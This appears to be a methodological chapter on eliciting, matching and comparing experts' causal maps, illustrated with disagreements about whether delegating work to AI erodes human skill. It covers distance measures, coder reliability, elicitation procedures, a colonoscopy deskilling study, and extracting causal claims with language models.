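Giving every expert the same fixed list of concepts makes their maps easy to compare, but it leaves out any concept that is not on the list. The experts may also understand the words differently. In *Comparing Conceptual Structures*, Shaw and Gaines describe two geographers who rated mapping techniques on the same scale, from "requires no model" to "requires model". They disagreed about whether a technique called probability mapping required a model, and when asked about this, they turned out to have different ideas of what counts as a model. A definition and an example beside each item would prevent some of these misunderstandings.

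If experts choose their own concepts, researchers can merge them afterwards. Causal Map calls this hard recoding. Researchers do most or all of the coding, then group the many overlapping labels into a shorter list, sometimes with AI. This keeps concepts that nobody anticipated, but it makes the comparison depend on how the researchers read each label. For example, a researcher trained in psychology may file a sociologist's "deskilling" under "lost ability" without realizing they made a choice. A second researcher can repeat the merging independently, though this will not help if both have the same training.

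The experts can also do the matching themselves. In Shaw and Gaines's procedure, the experts first agree on a set of cases. Each expert rates the cases on scales of their own choosing, then on the other experts' scales, without seeing the original ratings. If two experts' ratings on one scale agree, they are using its words in the same way, and if their ratings agree on two differently named scales, they may have two names for one concept. A colleague of one geographer clearly used four of the geographer's 12 scales in the same way and five differently, and the other three were uncertain.

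Matching ratings do not prove that two concepts are the same. One geographer's "mathematically complex" closely matched the other's "heavy computing load", probably because complex methods tend to need more computing. Similarly, if inspectors in every case had lost both control and ability, A and a sociologist would give matching ratings for deskilling even if one meant the loss of control and the other the loss of ability. To tell these meanings apart, the cases have to include some like North and East, where inspectors lost only one of the two.

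This procedure preserves more of what the experts mean than the others, but it takes a lot of their time. Each expert fills in as many sets of ratings as there are experts, so a group of 20 would have to fill in 20 sets each. The choice of procedure also depends on its purpose. *Consensus Knowledge Acquisition* (Trice and Davis, 1989) describes a program that helps two experts find and resolve discrepancies and produce a single knowledge base, which is useful for building one working system. For a study of disagreement, Shaw and Gaines' warning against forcing a false consensus is more relevant, because an expert who gives up a term to be agreeable may also give up a real objection.

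Two-level labels let an analyst both merge concepts and keep them separate. The analyst writes "deskilling: ability" for A and "deskilling: control" for the sociologist, and can compare the maps at either level. However, someone tracing a causal chain at the broad level may wrongly connect a link into "deskilling: control" with a link out of "deskilling: ability". Causal Map mentions a similar arrangement, a small set of labels with additional tags, but has not yet researched how well it works.

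Analysts need software to match thousands of labels. Causal Map calls one method magnetic relabelling, or magnetisation. The analyst writes a short list of target labels, called magnets, and a language model converts the magnets and the original labels into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The software then renames each original label after the magnet closest to it in meaning. Causal Map classes this as soft recoding, because the original labels are kept and the analyst can try other magnets.

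Text similarity is good at matching different terms that mean nearly the same thing, such as "skill erosion" and "deskilling", which is why La Malfa and colleagues used it to check for overlap between their categories. It is much worse at detecting when experts use the same term differently. If A and the sociologist both write "deskilling", the software will always match the two labels because they are identical. Adding each expert's definition or a sentence from the interview to the label can help the software distinguish them. Text similarity also handles opposites poorly, because "loss of skill" and "gain in skill" are about the same subject and often score as similar. The software may then attach both to the magnet "skill" without reversing any links, repeating the error in the table above across the whole set of maps.

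### Ready-made lists for AI

The AI Risk Repository could serve as a shared list, though it distinguishes only some of the meanings of deskilling. Slattery and colleagues collected 1,725 risks from 74 documents and sorted them into seven domains with 24 subdomains. Lost ability belongs under "loss of human agency and autonomy", and falling demand belongs under the subdomains for declining employment quality and the devaluation of human effort. Lost control over one's craft has no clear place because it reduces both workers' autonomy and the quality of their jobs.

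The main difficulty is that many of these categories of harm include causes as well as effects. The subdomain on agency, like the risk of the same name in the Delphi study of 272 experts, includes both delegation and the loss of ability. Using it would therefore merge delegation and skill into a single concept and lose the link between them that A and C dispute. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that the Repository does not record interactions between risks, and that they have not tested whether outside coders would classify risks consistently.

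La Malfa and colleagues asked 26 workers to classify risks from workplace agents using three different lists. With the Repository's list, 52 per cent of the answers fell into one domain, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". The researchers conclude that the list fits risks from workplace agents poorly. But some of those answers may have been right, because 39 per cent of the scenarios they generated were about agents' mistakes and faulty outputs.

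La Malfa and colleagues' framework has three layers: what the AI system can do, how people interact with it (the human interaction layer), and the wider effects on organisations and society (the systemic layer). The human interaction layer contains 91 per cent of the scenarios in which workers' capabilities erode, and the systemic layer contains 96 per cent of those in which people lose their jobs to AI. Asking experts which layer they have in mind would help to separate lost ability from lost demand. It would not isolate lost control, because the framework places managers who direct workers by AI-generated targets in the human interaction layer and the shift of bargaining power to employers in the systemic layer.

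These percentages come from 8,356 scenarios that a language model wrote and assigned to layers. The 45 workers who reviewed a sample rated how plausible and useful the scenarios were, but did not check the layer assignments. The percentages therefore reflect how one model applies the distinction, and experts might apply it differently.

The framework is also too coarse to replace the experts' concepts. Four-fifths of the scenarios under "capability erosion" are about workers who stop questioning or checking what the agent produces. On A's map, skill and the ability to check are separate, linked concepts, and putting them in one category would remove the link. The layers would work better as the second level of a two-level label, and the Repository as a checklist at the end of an interview. The interviewer could ask B, for example, whether the loss of human agency has effects that B left out.

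### What a shared vocabulary can erase

A sociologist might object that dividing deskilling into control, ability and demand already takes sides. In the craft work that Braverman contrasted with the modern factory, the same person planned the work and carried it out. On this view, an inspector who can write a report but has no say in its content has already lost part of the skill. Separating control from ability implies that this theory confuses two concepts. Qin and Cheon report that Braverman's critics think he romanticised craft work and made workers look too passive. An analyst should not settle that dispute through the choice of labels.

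Other theoretical differences remain even when experts share a vocabulary. The economist Alfred Marshall believed that thoughtful workers could learn something of management's purposes and methods from the instruction cards that told them what to do. Braverman ridiculed this, comparing it to reconstructing a whole animal from a fragment of bone. C's claim that inspectors learn from the AI's drafts resembles Marshall's. Both sides could use the same concepts and disagree only about a causal link between them, which a causal map can show.

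The usual reply to the sociologist is that the analyst can keep each expert's original wording beside the merged label, so that readers can see what the merging changed and the expert can contest it. But any calculation, including a score for how far two maps differ, will use only the merged labels. The analyst can therefore run the comparison twice, once with deskilling as a single concept and once with control and ability as separate concepts. If A and the sociologist agree only when the concepts are merged, they may be using the same word for different things, and an interviewer should ask each of them about control and ability separately.

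## Measuring how far two causal maps differ

Once an analyst has matched the experts' concepts, they can turn each causal map into a table of numbers and calculate how far apart any two maps are. A positive link becomes 1, a negative link becomes −1, and a pair of concepts with no link becomes 0. Four concepts make 12 ordered pairs. Seven of these are empty on all three experts' maps, which leaves five to compare:

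| Link | A | B | C | Gap, A and C | Gap, A and B | Gap, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delegation → skill | −1 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| skill → delegation | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| skill → ability to check | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| delegation → provider power | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| provider power → delegation | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | | | 2 | 4 | 6 |

Two experts' maps differ by 2 on a link if the experts give it opposite signs, and by 1 if only one of them draws it.

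### Distance ratios and shared links

Langfield-Smith and Wirth (1992), in *Measuring Differences Between Cognitive Maps*, proposed some of the first measures of this kind. Their approach led to the distance ratio, which divides the total gap by the largest total possible:

distance = Σ |a_ij − b_ij| / (2 × number of ordered pairs)

Here a_ij and b_ij are the two experts' numbers for the link from concept i to concept j. With 12 pairs the largest possible total is 24, so the distance is 2/24 = 0.08 between A and C, 4/24 = 0.17 between A and B, and 6/24 = 0.25 between B and C.

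Another measure, the Jaccard index, divides the number of links that appear on both maps by the number that appear on at least one. If links with opposite signs count as different, A and C share two links out of four (0.5), A and B share one out of five (0.2), and B and C share none. Schaffernicht and Groesser (2009) point out in *What's in a mental model of a dynamic system* that some measures of overlap ignore signs. A and C would then get a perfect score, because their links are in the same places.

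Both measures put A closer to C than to B, but the distance ratio makes every pair of maps look similar. Its denominator includes links that neither expert drew, and most causal maps leave most pairs of concepts unlinked. Two maps with three links each can differ by at most 6/24, so B and C, at 0.25, are as different as possible. The problem is worse for larger maps. Two maps of 20 concepts, each with 25 links and none in common, would be only 50/760, or about 0.07, apart.

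Schaffernicht and Groesser's own example has this problem. They compared two textbook maps of a company whose growth outruns its capacity, one with 11 links and the other with 17. The distance was 0.11, which they took to mean that the maps were very similar. Yet the maps share only three of their 25 distinct links, or 12 per cent.

Analysts can also compare features of whole maps. Density is the number of links divided by the number possible, and A, B and C all have a density of 3/12. The simplest measure of a concept's centrality is the number of links into and out of it. Skill is the most central concept for A and C, with three links, while for B it is delegation. Centrality distinguishes B's map from the other two, but not A's from C's, which differ only in the sign of one link.

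### Concepts that one expert lacks

These calculations assume that an expert who left a pair empty was denying that one concept directly affects the other. That is reasonable only if an interviewer asked about all 12 pairs. If the experts had drawn their maps freely, A would have left out provider power and B would have left out the ability to check, but each may have had no opinion on the concept they left out.

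Markóczy and Goldberg (1995), in *A Method for Eliciting and Comparing Causal Maps*, refined the distance ratio so that analysts have to state how they interpret missing information. There are three settings, which give very different results for the three experts:

| Treatment of a concept that only one expert uses | A and C | A and B | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
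| Count a gap of 1 for each link drawn to or from it | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Count a gap of 1 for each link that its user could have drawn to or from it | 0.17 | 0.75 | 0.92 |

Ignoring the concept treats its absence as no opinion. In the comparison of A and B, this leaves only delegation and skill, and the experts differ by 1 out of a possible 4. The middle setting treats the absence as a denial of the links the other expert drew. The strictest setting distinguishes considering a concept from never having thought of it, so even the links that B considered and rejected count as differences from A. A and C use the same three concepts, so the distance between them is the same under every setting.

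The choice matters even more on larger maps. Schaffernicht and Groesser compared two maps that share six concepts out of 15. They selected the strictest setting but counted only the links on the maps, as the middle setting requires. Counting every possible link would have raised the distance from 0.11 to 0.74, and ignoring the unshared concepts would have lowered it to 0.07.

If A says, when asked, that providers' power doesn't affect delegation, the analyst can enter a zero. If A has no opinion, the analyst can leave the pair blank and drop it from the comparison, and should then report how many pairs remain.

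### What similarity would look like by chance

Two people who drew links at random would still have some in common. According to the guide to the mapping software *Pathfinder Networks*, this chance overlap follows the hypergeometric distribution, which also gives the probability of drawing a certain number of aces in a hand of cards. The software uses the distribution to calculate how much overlap to expect.

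Suppose two people each place three links at random among the 12 pairs. Their maps will have at least one link in the same place 62 per cent of the time, so the single link that A and B share is weak evidence that they think alike. A and C have all three links in the same places, which would happen by chance only once in 220 times. If the signs are random too, the average distance between two maps is 0.22. A and C are much closer than that, A and B are a little closer, and B and C are slightly further apart.

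Random maps are a low standard, however. Nearly everyone who studies AI and work might agree on a few obvious links, which would make any two experts' maps more alike than expected by chance. To find out whether two economists think more alike than an economist and a psychologist, the analyst has to compare the maps of many pairs of experts.

*Measuring beliefs* (Markoczy, 1997) tested a similar idea on 91 managers. Management researchers had often used managers' background characteristics as a substitute for measuring their beliefs. Some of the most commonly cited characteristics were related to the managers' beliefs, but Markoczy argued that this did not justify the substitution. Similarly, even if economists were more likely than psychologists to draw B's loop, an analyst could not assume that a particular economist believed in it.

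### Loops and levels of detail

Distance ratios weight all links equally, regardless of their position on the map. A and C disagree only about the sign of one link, which determines whether their loop is reinforcing or balancing. This disagreement adds no more to the distance than one about the sign of a link outside any loop.

Markóczy and Goldberg's formula lets the analyst add a penalty for opposite signs, but an opposite sign would have to count more than four times as much as a missing link to make A closer to B than to C. That weight would be too high for other maps, where the disputed link might not lead to any important outcome.

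Schaffernicht and Groesser suggest comparing loops as well as concepts and links. Their two textbook maps contain the same four main loops with the same signs, although one map shows them in more detail. When compared by their loops, the maps are almost identical, despite sharing so few links. *Automating the comparison of mental models of dynamical systems* describes software that calculates separate distance ratios for individual elements, for loops and for the whole model. Someone still has to decide whether two loops are the same, because the same loop may pass through different concepts on different maps.

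Differences in level of detail also inflate the ordinary distance ratio. *Mental model comparison* identifies this problem in maps where one person puts intermediate concepts between two concepts that another person links directly. Suppose a fourth expert draws a negative link straight from delegation to the ability to check. A reaches the same conclusion through skill, but the calculation counts the fourth expert's link and the two links on A's path as three differences.

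*Mental models of dynamic systems are different* offers a solution and illustrates it with data from nine participants. The analyst selects concepts at a similar level of detail and replaces the chain between each pair with a single link that keeps the chain's overall sign and any delay. A's path through skill becomes (−)(+) = −, which matches the fourth expert's link. This compression is unsuitable for comparing A with C, because removing skill would reduce their loop to a link from delegation to itself, which many distance calculations ignore.

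### Comparing what the maps predict

Two maps can have most of their links in common and still lead to opposite forecasts. To compare forecasts, the analyst introduces the same change on each map and looks at the results. If the map has no loops, tracing the paths is enough. The maps of A, B and C all have loops, so the analyst can run them as fuzzy cognitive maps, here with the smoother function that stopped C's artificial cycle. Each run starts at today's levels:

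| Change | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation rises temporarily | Delegation stays high; skill and ability to check stay low | Delegation and provider power stay high; skill stays low | Everything returns to today's level |
| Training keeps skill high | Delegation falls; ability to check rises | Nothing else changes | Delegation falls; ability to check rises |
| Regulation keeps provider power low | Nothing else changes | Delegation falls; skill rises | Nothing else changes |

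After a temporary rise in delegation, A and B both expect delegation to remain high and skill to remain low, while C expects society to recover. The final values of the four concepts differ by an average of 0.33 between A and B, and 0.49 between A and C. The distance ratio gives the opposite order, placing A closer to C than to B.

A and C, however, agree about both policies, while B expects the opposite. A is therefore closer to B on what will happen if nobody intervenes, but closer to C on which interventions would work. The analyst has to decide which of these questions the comparison should answer before reporting that two experts agree.

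As with any fuzzy cognitive map, the results depend on the function and strengths the analyst chooses, so comparing the directions of change is safer than comparing exact values.

### Finding the disagreements that matter

When two maps differ on many links, the analyst needs to know which differences lead to different conclusions. *Detecting and measuring crucial differences between cognitive maps* (Septer, Dijkstra and Stokman, 2012) studied this among the staff of two Dutch inspection agencies that had merged in 2006. Management expected that combining two inspections into one visit would raise productivity, but many employees disagreed.

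Septer and colleagues interviewed ten employees and used their answers to choose eight concepts and 22 links. They then sent a questionnaire to 247 employees, and 151 completed it. Respondents rated the strength of nearly every link from −3 to 3. They could also answer "I don't know", which distinguished those who had no opinion about a link from those who thought it did not exist. Questionnaires are also much easier to analyse than free drawings. In *Measuring cognition is not exotic*, Markóczy and Goldberg accept that their own mapping method is tedious and argue that a good questionnaire can often capture the same beliefs.

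Septer and colleagues calculated what each employee should think of the merger by first working out its effect along every indirect path to four goals: productivity, quality, collaboration and job satisfaction.

effect along a path = product of the link strengths / 3^(number of links − 1)

In one employee's map, the merger changed the IT systems with strength 2, and the new systems affected productivity with strength −1. The effect along that path is 2 × (−1)/3 = −0.67. Dividing by a power of 3 keeps long paths on the same scale as short ones. The researchers averaged the effects over all possible paths to each goal, and then over the four goals.

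Among the 94 employees in the analysis, this score had a correlation of 0.57 with their attitude to the merger, so it accounts for about a third of the variation in attitudes. This suggests that the maps capture something relevant. But the survey took place a year after the merger, and employees who already disliked the merger may have given negative answers about its effects for that reason.

Septer and colleagues then replaced everyone's answer on one link with the group average and recalculated the scores. The more the scores converged, the more that link mattered:

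| Link | Rank by size of disagreement | Fall in the variance of scores if everyone agreed |
|---|---|---|
| merger → responsibility | 1 | 58% |
| new tasks → collaboration | 7 | 31% |
| new tasks → job satisfaction | 2 | 26% |
| merger → job satisfaction | 3 | 8% |

Employees disagreed far more about how the merger affected job satisfaction than about how new tasks affected collaboration. But agreeing on the effect of new tasks would have done more to reconcile their scores, because collaboration was a goal in itself and also affected productivity and quality. A facilitator who chose links only by the amount of disagreement would therefore have spent time on the less useful one.

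Testing links one at a time can also miss important combinations. Agreement on the merger's effect on job satisfaction would have reduced the variance by 8 per cent, and agreement on its effect on collaboration by 9 per cent, but agreement on both would have reduced it by 63 per cent. The employees' differences on these two links partly cancelled each other out, so resolving only one would have removed what was partly offsetting the other.

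This method works only on maps without loops. Averaging doesn't suit A and C either, because the average of −1 and 1 is 0, which would delete a link that both experts believe exists. The analyst can instead put one expert's answer into the other's map and see whether the conclusion changes. If A's map uses C's sign for the link from delegation to skill, it becomes identical to C's, and a rise in delegation no longer lasts. The two experts also forecast the ability to check differently, but this follows from the same disputed sign and needs no separate discussion.

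A and B disagree on four links, each with a gap of 1, so the size of the disagreement doesn't show where to start. Giving A each of B's answers in turn does:

| Change to A's map | Does a temporary rise in delegation last? | Does training reduce delegation? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes |
| Remove skill → delegation | No | No |
| Remove skill → ability to check | Yes | Yes |
| Add delegation → provider power | Yes | Yes |
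| Add provider power → delegation | Yes | Yes |

Only the link from skill to delegation changes either answer, so an interviewer should begin by asking A and B whether less skilled people delegate more. The two links with provider power seem irrelevant because neither forms a loop without the other. But if A removed the link from skill to delegation and added both of these, a rise in delegation would still last, for B's reasons.

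Testing every combination quickly becomes impossible, because trying three strengths for each of 22 links would take more than 31 billion runs. *Analyzing and Simplifying Model Uncertainty in Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (Lavin and Giabbanelli, 2017) presents a way to identify the links whose range of strengths matters when experts disagree, so that analysts can concentrate on those.

The links that experts agree on are worth testing in the same way. A and C both believe that skill lowers delegation. Suppose skilled people in fact delegate more, because they trust themselves to catch the AI's mistakes. A's loop would then be balancing and C's would be reinforcing, so A would have to expect a rise in delegation to fade and C would have to expect it to last. No measure of the distance between their maps would draw attention to this link, because the maps agree on it.

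## Reliability and validity of elicited maps

On the distance ratio, A's map and C's map are 0.08 apart. That figure means little if A's own map would change by as much from one month to the next, or if another coder would have drawn a different map from the same interview. "Is this map any good?" combines five questions:

1. Do two coders find the same links in the same text?
2. Does the expert give the same map a month later?
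3. Do two elicitation procedures give the same map?
4. Does the map show what the expert believes?
5. Is the belief true?

Questions 1 to 3 are about reliability, which is whether repeating the work gives the same result. Questions 4 and 5 are about validity, or whether the map accurately represents the expert's beliefs and society itself. High reliability does not guarantee validity. If two coders misread B's remark that agencies must be delegating a lot "because" inspectors cannot write, and do so in the same way, they will agree perfectly on a loop that B does not believe exists.

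### Agreement between coders

Suppose two coders read 100 passages and mark those in which the speaker states a causal link. Both see a link in 40 passages, neither sees one in another 40, and they split on the remaining 20. They agree on 80 per cent of the passages, but they would have agreed on some of them by guessing. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. The University of Michigan's *Appendix B (Cohen’s Kappa)* gives the formula:

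kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the 20 split passages divide evenly, each coder has marked 50 of the 100. Two coders who each marked half the passages at random would, on average, both mark a quarter of them and both skip another quarter, so chance agreement is 0.5. Kappa is then (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and zero or less means the coders did no better than chance.

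Causal claims are often rarer than this. In 100 passages from a long speech, both coders might see a link in 5, neither in 85, and each coder alone in 5 of the remaining 10. They agree on 90 per cent of the passages, but chance agreement is 0.82, so kappa is only 0.44. A study that reports 90 per cent agreement may therefore have less reliable coders than one that reports 80 per cent.

Agreement on links also overstates agreement on maps. If two coders each time have an independent 80 per cent chance of agreeing on one of A's three links, they will agree on the whole map only 51 per cent of the time. Even coders who agreed on every assertion could differ in how they merge the assertions into a map.

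Coders usually discuss their disagreements and then code again. Their kappa will rise if they recode the passages they have just discussed, but a third coder using the same manual might not agree with them as closely. Coding new passages gives a fairer score, and researchers can calculate it the same way when one of the coders is a language model.

### The same expert a month later

People do not always give the same causal judgments twice, even within one sitting. Klintwall, Bellander and Cervin (2021), in *Perceived Causal Problem Networks*, asked 231 people with symptoms of depression to pick 7 to 15 problems they had experienced that week, such as worrying or poor sleep. For each problem, respondents could name up to three of the others as causes. They divided 100 per cent among the causes they named and "other causes", then immediately did the ratings again.

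The average correlation between a person's first and second ratings was 0.53 for individual links and 0.81 for centrality, a score for how much each problem contributes to the others. Klintwall and colleagues think respondents tended to name the same strong causes both times but changed their minds about what those problems caused. Their centrality score also includes the severity of each problem, so some of its stability may be unrelated to causal beliefs.

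If experts on AI behave similarly, A might emphasise skill in both interviews but leave out the arrow from skill to delegation in the second. The two maps would look alike, but the second would lack the loop. A month between interviews could make the results worse, because A would have forgotten the earlier answers. But someone who has argued about deskilling for years may have firmer views than someone who has just been asked what causes their insomnia.

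Some changes are not errors, since A may have read a new study in the meantime. The interviewer can show A both versions of a changed link, without saying which is newer, and ask which is right and why. Any difference A can't explain is a baseline for comparing experts. If A's two maps are also 0.08 apart for no reason A can give, a distance of 0.08 between A and C is no evidence that they disagree. To find out whether they do, the interviewer would have to ask both of them about the disputed link again.

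### Questions or a blank page

*Causal Cognitive Mapping in the Organizational Strategy Field* (Hodgkinson, Maule and Bown, 2004) compared asking people about every pair of concepts with letting them draw their maps freely. The pairwise questions produced more elaborate maps, but participants found the questions harder and less engaging than drawing, and less representative, presumably of how they thought about the problem.

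An elaborate map could contain links that people forget to draw, or links they would never have thought of without being asked. To tell these apart, researchers need a system whose real causal structure they know. Tatlidil, Sloman and colleagues (2025), in *A comparison of methods to elicit causal structure*, used household objects. One group of participants drew arrows between the parts of an object. Another group answered questions about pairs of parts, such as whether a desk lamp's bulb would still give light if someone removed the outlet. The researchers then compared both groups' maps with their own map of how the object works. The first experiment used four lights, and the second used ten objects, most of them more complex, including a bicycle and a toilet:

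| | Lights: drawing | Lights: questions | Ten objects: drawing | Ten objects: questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of real links that people included | 54% | 75% | 29% | 54% |
| Share of absent links that people included | 12% | 18% | 9% | 23% |
| Average number of links | 4.7 | 7.0 | 8.4 | 21.8 |

The questions elicited many more of the real links but also more false ones. Tatlidil and colleagues used a measure that takes both into account and concluded that the questions give more accurate maps. The questions' advantage was smaller in the second experiment, where it was statistically significant for only three of the ten objects.

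A method that is more accurate by this measure can still produce a map with a larger share of false links. Suppose a system has 100 possible links, of which 20 are real. At the rates in the second experiment, the questions would yield about 11 real links and 18 false ones, while drawing would yield about 6 real links and 7 false ones. The problem would probably be worse for causal maps of society, because most of them leave most pairs unlinked.

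The comparison may also have favoured the questions. The researchers' map of a kerosene lamp treats fuel and fire as necessary for the chimney to prevent smoke, because without them there would be no smoke to prevent. A question about removing the fuel leads people to that answer, but someone drawing a map freely probably wouldn't think of it.

Pairwise questions suit a study that compares many experts, because every expert considers the same links and a zero means the expert rejected that link. Free drawing suits a workshop whose members have to act on the result, since people are more likely to use a map they recognise as their own. However, *The efficiency and effectiveness of utilizing diagrams in interviews* reports that 39 per cent of 64 interviewees expressed discomfort about drawing a diagram themselves (participatory diagramming), compared with 9 per cent for prepared diagrams (graphic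 elicitation).

An interviewer can combine the procedures by letting the expert draw first and then asking about missing links, starting with any that would close a loop. It helps to record which arrows the expert drew unprompted, because if B adds an arrow from skill to delegation only when asked, B may have overlooked it at first or may just be agreeing with a plausible suggestion.

Neither procedure works well with a vague topic. According to *Fuzzy cognitive mapping in participatory research and decision making*, a review of mapping projects, participants found it hard to link concepts when the central issue was too broad. "AI's effect on society" would have this problem, whereas "public agencies' dependence on AI" is specific enough for an expert to reason about. The review also reports that many Indigenous participants insisted that all the concepts were equally important, although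 the projects asked for weights from one to five. Weights collected from people who reject the scale would show little about what they believe.

### Whether the expert believes the map

People overestimate how well they can explain things. Psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. They asked people to rate how well they understood devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to explain in writing, step by step, how the devices work. People lowered their ratings after trying to explain them. An expert might similarly draw an arrow from skill to delegation with confidence, then find, when asked, that they can name very few of the steps between the two.

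This is a good reason to ask for the mechanism behind each link, but the links can still be useful without one. Someone who cannot explain how a toilet works still knows that pressing the handle flushes it. Similarly, A may be right that less skilled inspectors delegate more, even if A does not know whether they do so because they lack confidence or because their managers insist.

A second objection is that people state theories they do not act on. Hodgkinson, Sund and Galavan (2018), in *Exploring Methods in Managerial and Organizational Cognition*, describe a technique called policy capturing, in which researchers show a person many scenarios with systematically varied features and use statistics to work out which features drive the person's decisions. These often differ from the features the person claims to use. Suppose A forecasts dependence on AI at 30 invented agencies, and the forecasts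 vary with the provider's power but hardly at all with the inspectors' skill. A's map would then be a poor guide to how A makes forecasts.

A's map could still be an accurate record of what A believes about agencies. The evidence against self-report mainly concerns whether people can say what caused their own answers, such as A's "30 per cent", whereas the map describes what A thinks causes an agency to become dependent. A may have made the 30 forecasts quickly, using provider power as a convenient clue, and thought much harder about the map. A government that wants reasons it can examine may therefore find the map more useful, but the mismatch between the map and the forecasts is important if it wants to know how much weight to give the forecasts.

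Researchers can also ask A to think aloud while making a forecast, and note which causes A mentions. This shows whether A uses the causal links on the map when nobody is asking about causes. The chapter cites evidence that thinking aloud does not disturb people's thoughts or performance when it is done according to established guidelines.

Perhaps the hardest objection to answer is that the expert may not have held the belief before the interview. Tatlidil and colleagues suggest that people do not necessarily store fixed models of how things work, and may construct them in response to the questions. A belief that the expert forms while drawing the map can still be sincere and well reasoned, but it is not evidence of what the expert thought beforehand. A belief that was only a response to the task probably won't last, so a retest a month later should help to identify it.

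An interviewer can also ask the expert to predict effects that the map implies, preferably in a separate session and without the map in view. On A's map, a training programme that keeps skill high reduces delegation and improves the ability to check AI's work, while a limit on providers' power changes neither delegation nor skill. Someone who chose at random between "rise", "fall" and "no change" would have a 1 in 81 chance of matching all four predictions.

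If A's predictions match the map for three policies but A expects the limit on providers to reduce delegation, A probably believes in B's link from provider power to delegation and left it off the map. The interviewer should point out the conflict and let A decide whether to change the map or the prediction. If all four predictions matched, that would show that the map captures A's reasoning about these policies, though A could still be wrong about society.

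### Testing a map against the world

A map of slow social change is very hard to validate as a whole. The maps of A and B both predict that after a rise in delegation, delegation will stay high and skill will stay low, so statistics showing this in 2050 would fit both maps. Even four concepts allow 531,441 possible maps, because each of the 12 ordered pairs can have a positive link, a negative link or none, and many of these maps would fit the same trend. There is also no otherwise similar society without AI to use as a comparison. Comparing countries does not solve this, because they differ in many other ways and most of them buy AI from the same few companies.

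Researchers can test a single link much sooner by changing the cause for some people, leaving it alone for others and comparing the results. A link confirmed in individuals may not hold for an organization. For example, delegation could harm individuals' skills while an agency maintains its overall skill by hiring. But if a link fails such a test, that is a good reason to revise the map.

Few AI researchers seem to be running tests of this kind. Chalkidis and Søgaard searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025 and found none on deskilling. The best-known test of the link from delegation to skill is the colonoscopy study of 19 experienced doctors.

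### Colonoscopy after exposure to AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021. The tool marks possible polyps on the doctor's screen. After its introduction, the examination date determined whether the tool was on or off. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. It excluded the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the tool.

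Before the introduction, doctors found at least one adenoma (a precancerous growth) in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4 per cent. Afterwards they found one in 145 of 648, or 22.4 per cent. The difference of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The doctors had already learned the skill, with an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

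After AI was introduced, patients were randomly assigned to have it or not, but all the doctors were exposed to it. The 6-point fall therefore comes from comparing two periods, and anything else that changed between them could have contributed.

Workload did change. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Doctors may have been more rushed, like the building inspector whose extra site visits left less time to check reports. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on how long the doctors spent withdrawing the endoscope, which would have helped to test this. Patients from the waiting list may also have been less likely to have adenomas.

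The results with AI switched on are a further reason for caution. Doctors using the tool found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, more than the 22.4 per cent they found without it in the same months but no better than the 28.4 per cent found before it was introduced. A rise in workload or a change in patients would explain why both later rates were low, but so would deskilling if the AI made up for only part of the loss. Budzyń and colleagues favour deskilling as the explanation, and suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefits of AI because exposure to it had weakened the doctors' unaided performance.

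Even if AI did cause the fall, it may not have caused deskilling in A's sense, which is losing the ability to do the work through lack of practice. The researchers suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. A doctor who has lost attention in this way might recover within days of giving up the tool, but regaining a lost ability would take practice.

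Some evidence also supports C. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study a "reassuring signal" for AI-assisted colonoscopy. If doctors learn from the polyps the AI points out, C's positive link from delegation to skill could be right in some settings and A's negative link in others. The Polish result should therefore make A only somewhat more confident, and C need not abandon the link.

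Budzyń and colleagues call for stronger studies, such as randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works for one period with AI and another without. But if exposure to AI causes a lasting loss of skill, doctors who start with AI will carry that loss into their second period. Assigning each doctor at random to one condition for the whole trial, then testing everyone without AI, would avoid this problem.

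Such a trial could show whether delegation lowers skill among these doctors, but A and B both expect that it does, so the result could not settle which of them is right. They disagree about whether lower skill leads to more delegation. The Polish study could not test this either, because the date determined whether AI was available and the doctors could not choose to use it more. To test it, researchers would have to give doctors that choice, retrain a randomly chosen half, and see whether the retrained doctors used AI less.

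## Extracting causal claims with language models

Drawing one expert's causal map by hand takes hours of interviewing and coding. But many experts have already explained their views on AI in papers, speeches and podcasts, which language models can code quickly. Powell, Caldas Cabral and Mishan, in *A workflow for collecting and understanding stories at scale*, spent about 20 dollars in fees to code a large set of interviews. The resulting map is useful only if it shows what the speaker believes, and a language model can easily write down what people usually believe instead.

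### From a sentence to a map

Suppose A says on a podcast: "Since agencies let AI write their reports, young inspectors have stopped learning to write them, so they can't spot its mistakes." A language model can turn this into part of a causal map in five steps:

1. Find the causal claims. There are two here, joined by "so".
2. Mark the cause, the effect and the sign of each claim.
3. Keep the quotation, so that a person can check the link against A's words.
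4. Replace A's wording with standard labels.
5. Add the links to A's map.

| Cause in the text | Effect in the text | Sign | Link on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies let AI write reports | Young inspectors learn to write them | − | delegation → skill |
| Young inspectors learn to write them | They spot the AI's mistakes | + | skill → ability to check |

The second sign is positive because the two things A describes move in the same direction. It is easy to get wrong because both are getting worse, which sounds negative.

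Causal claims are harder to find when no word like "since" or "so" marks them. *Capturing causal claims* (2025), which presents a language model trained to find causal sentences in social science papers, notes that authors in these fields do not always state causality explicitly. If A had said only that agencies let AI write their reports and that young inspectors can't write them, the model would have to infer whether A meant the first to explain the second.

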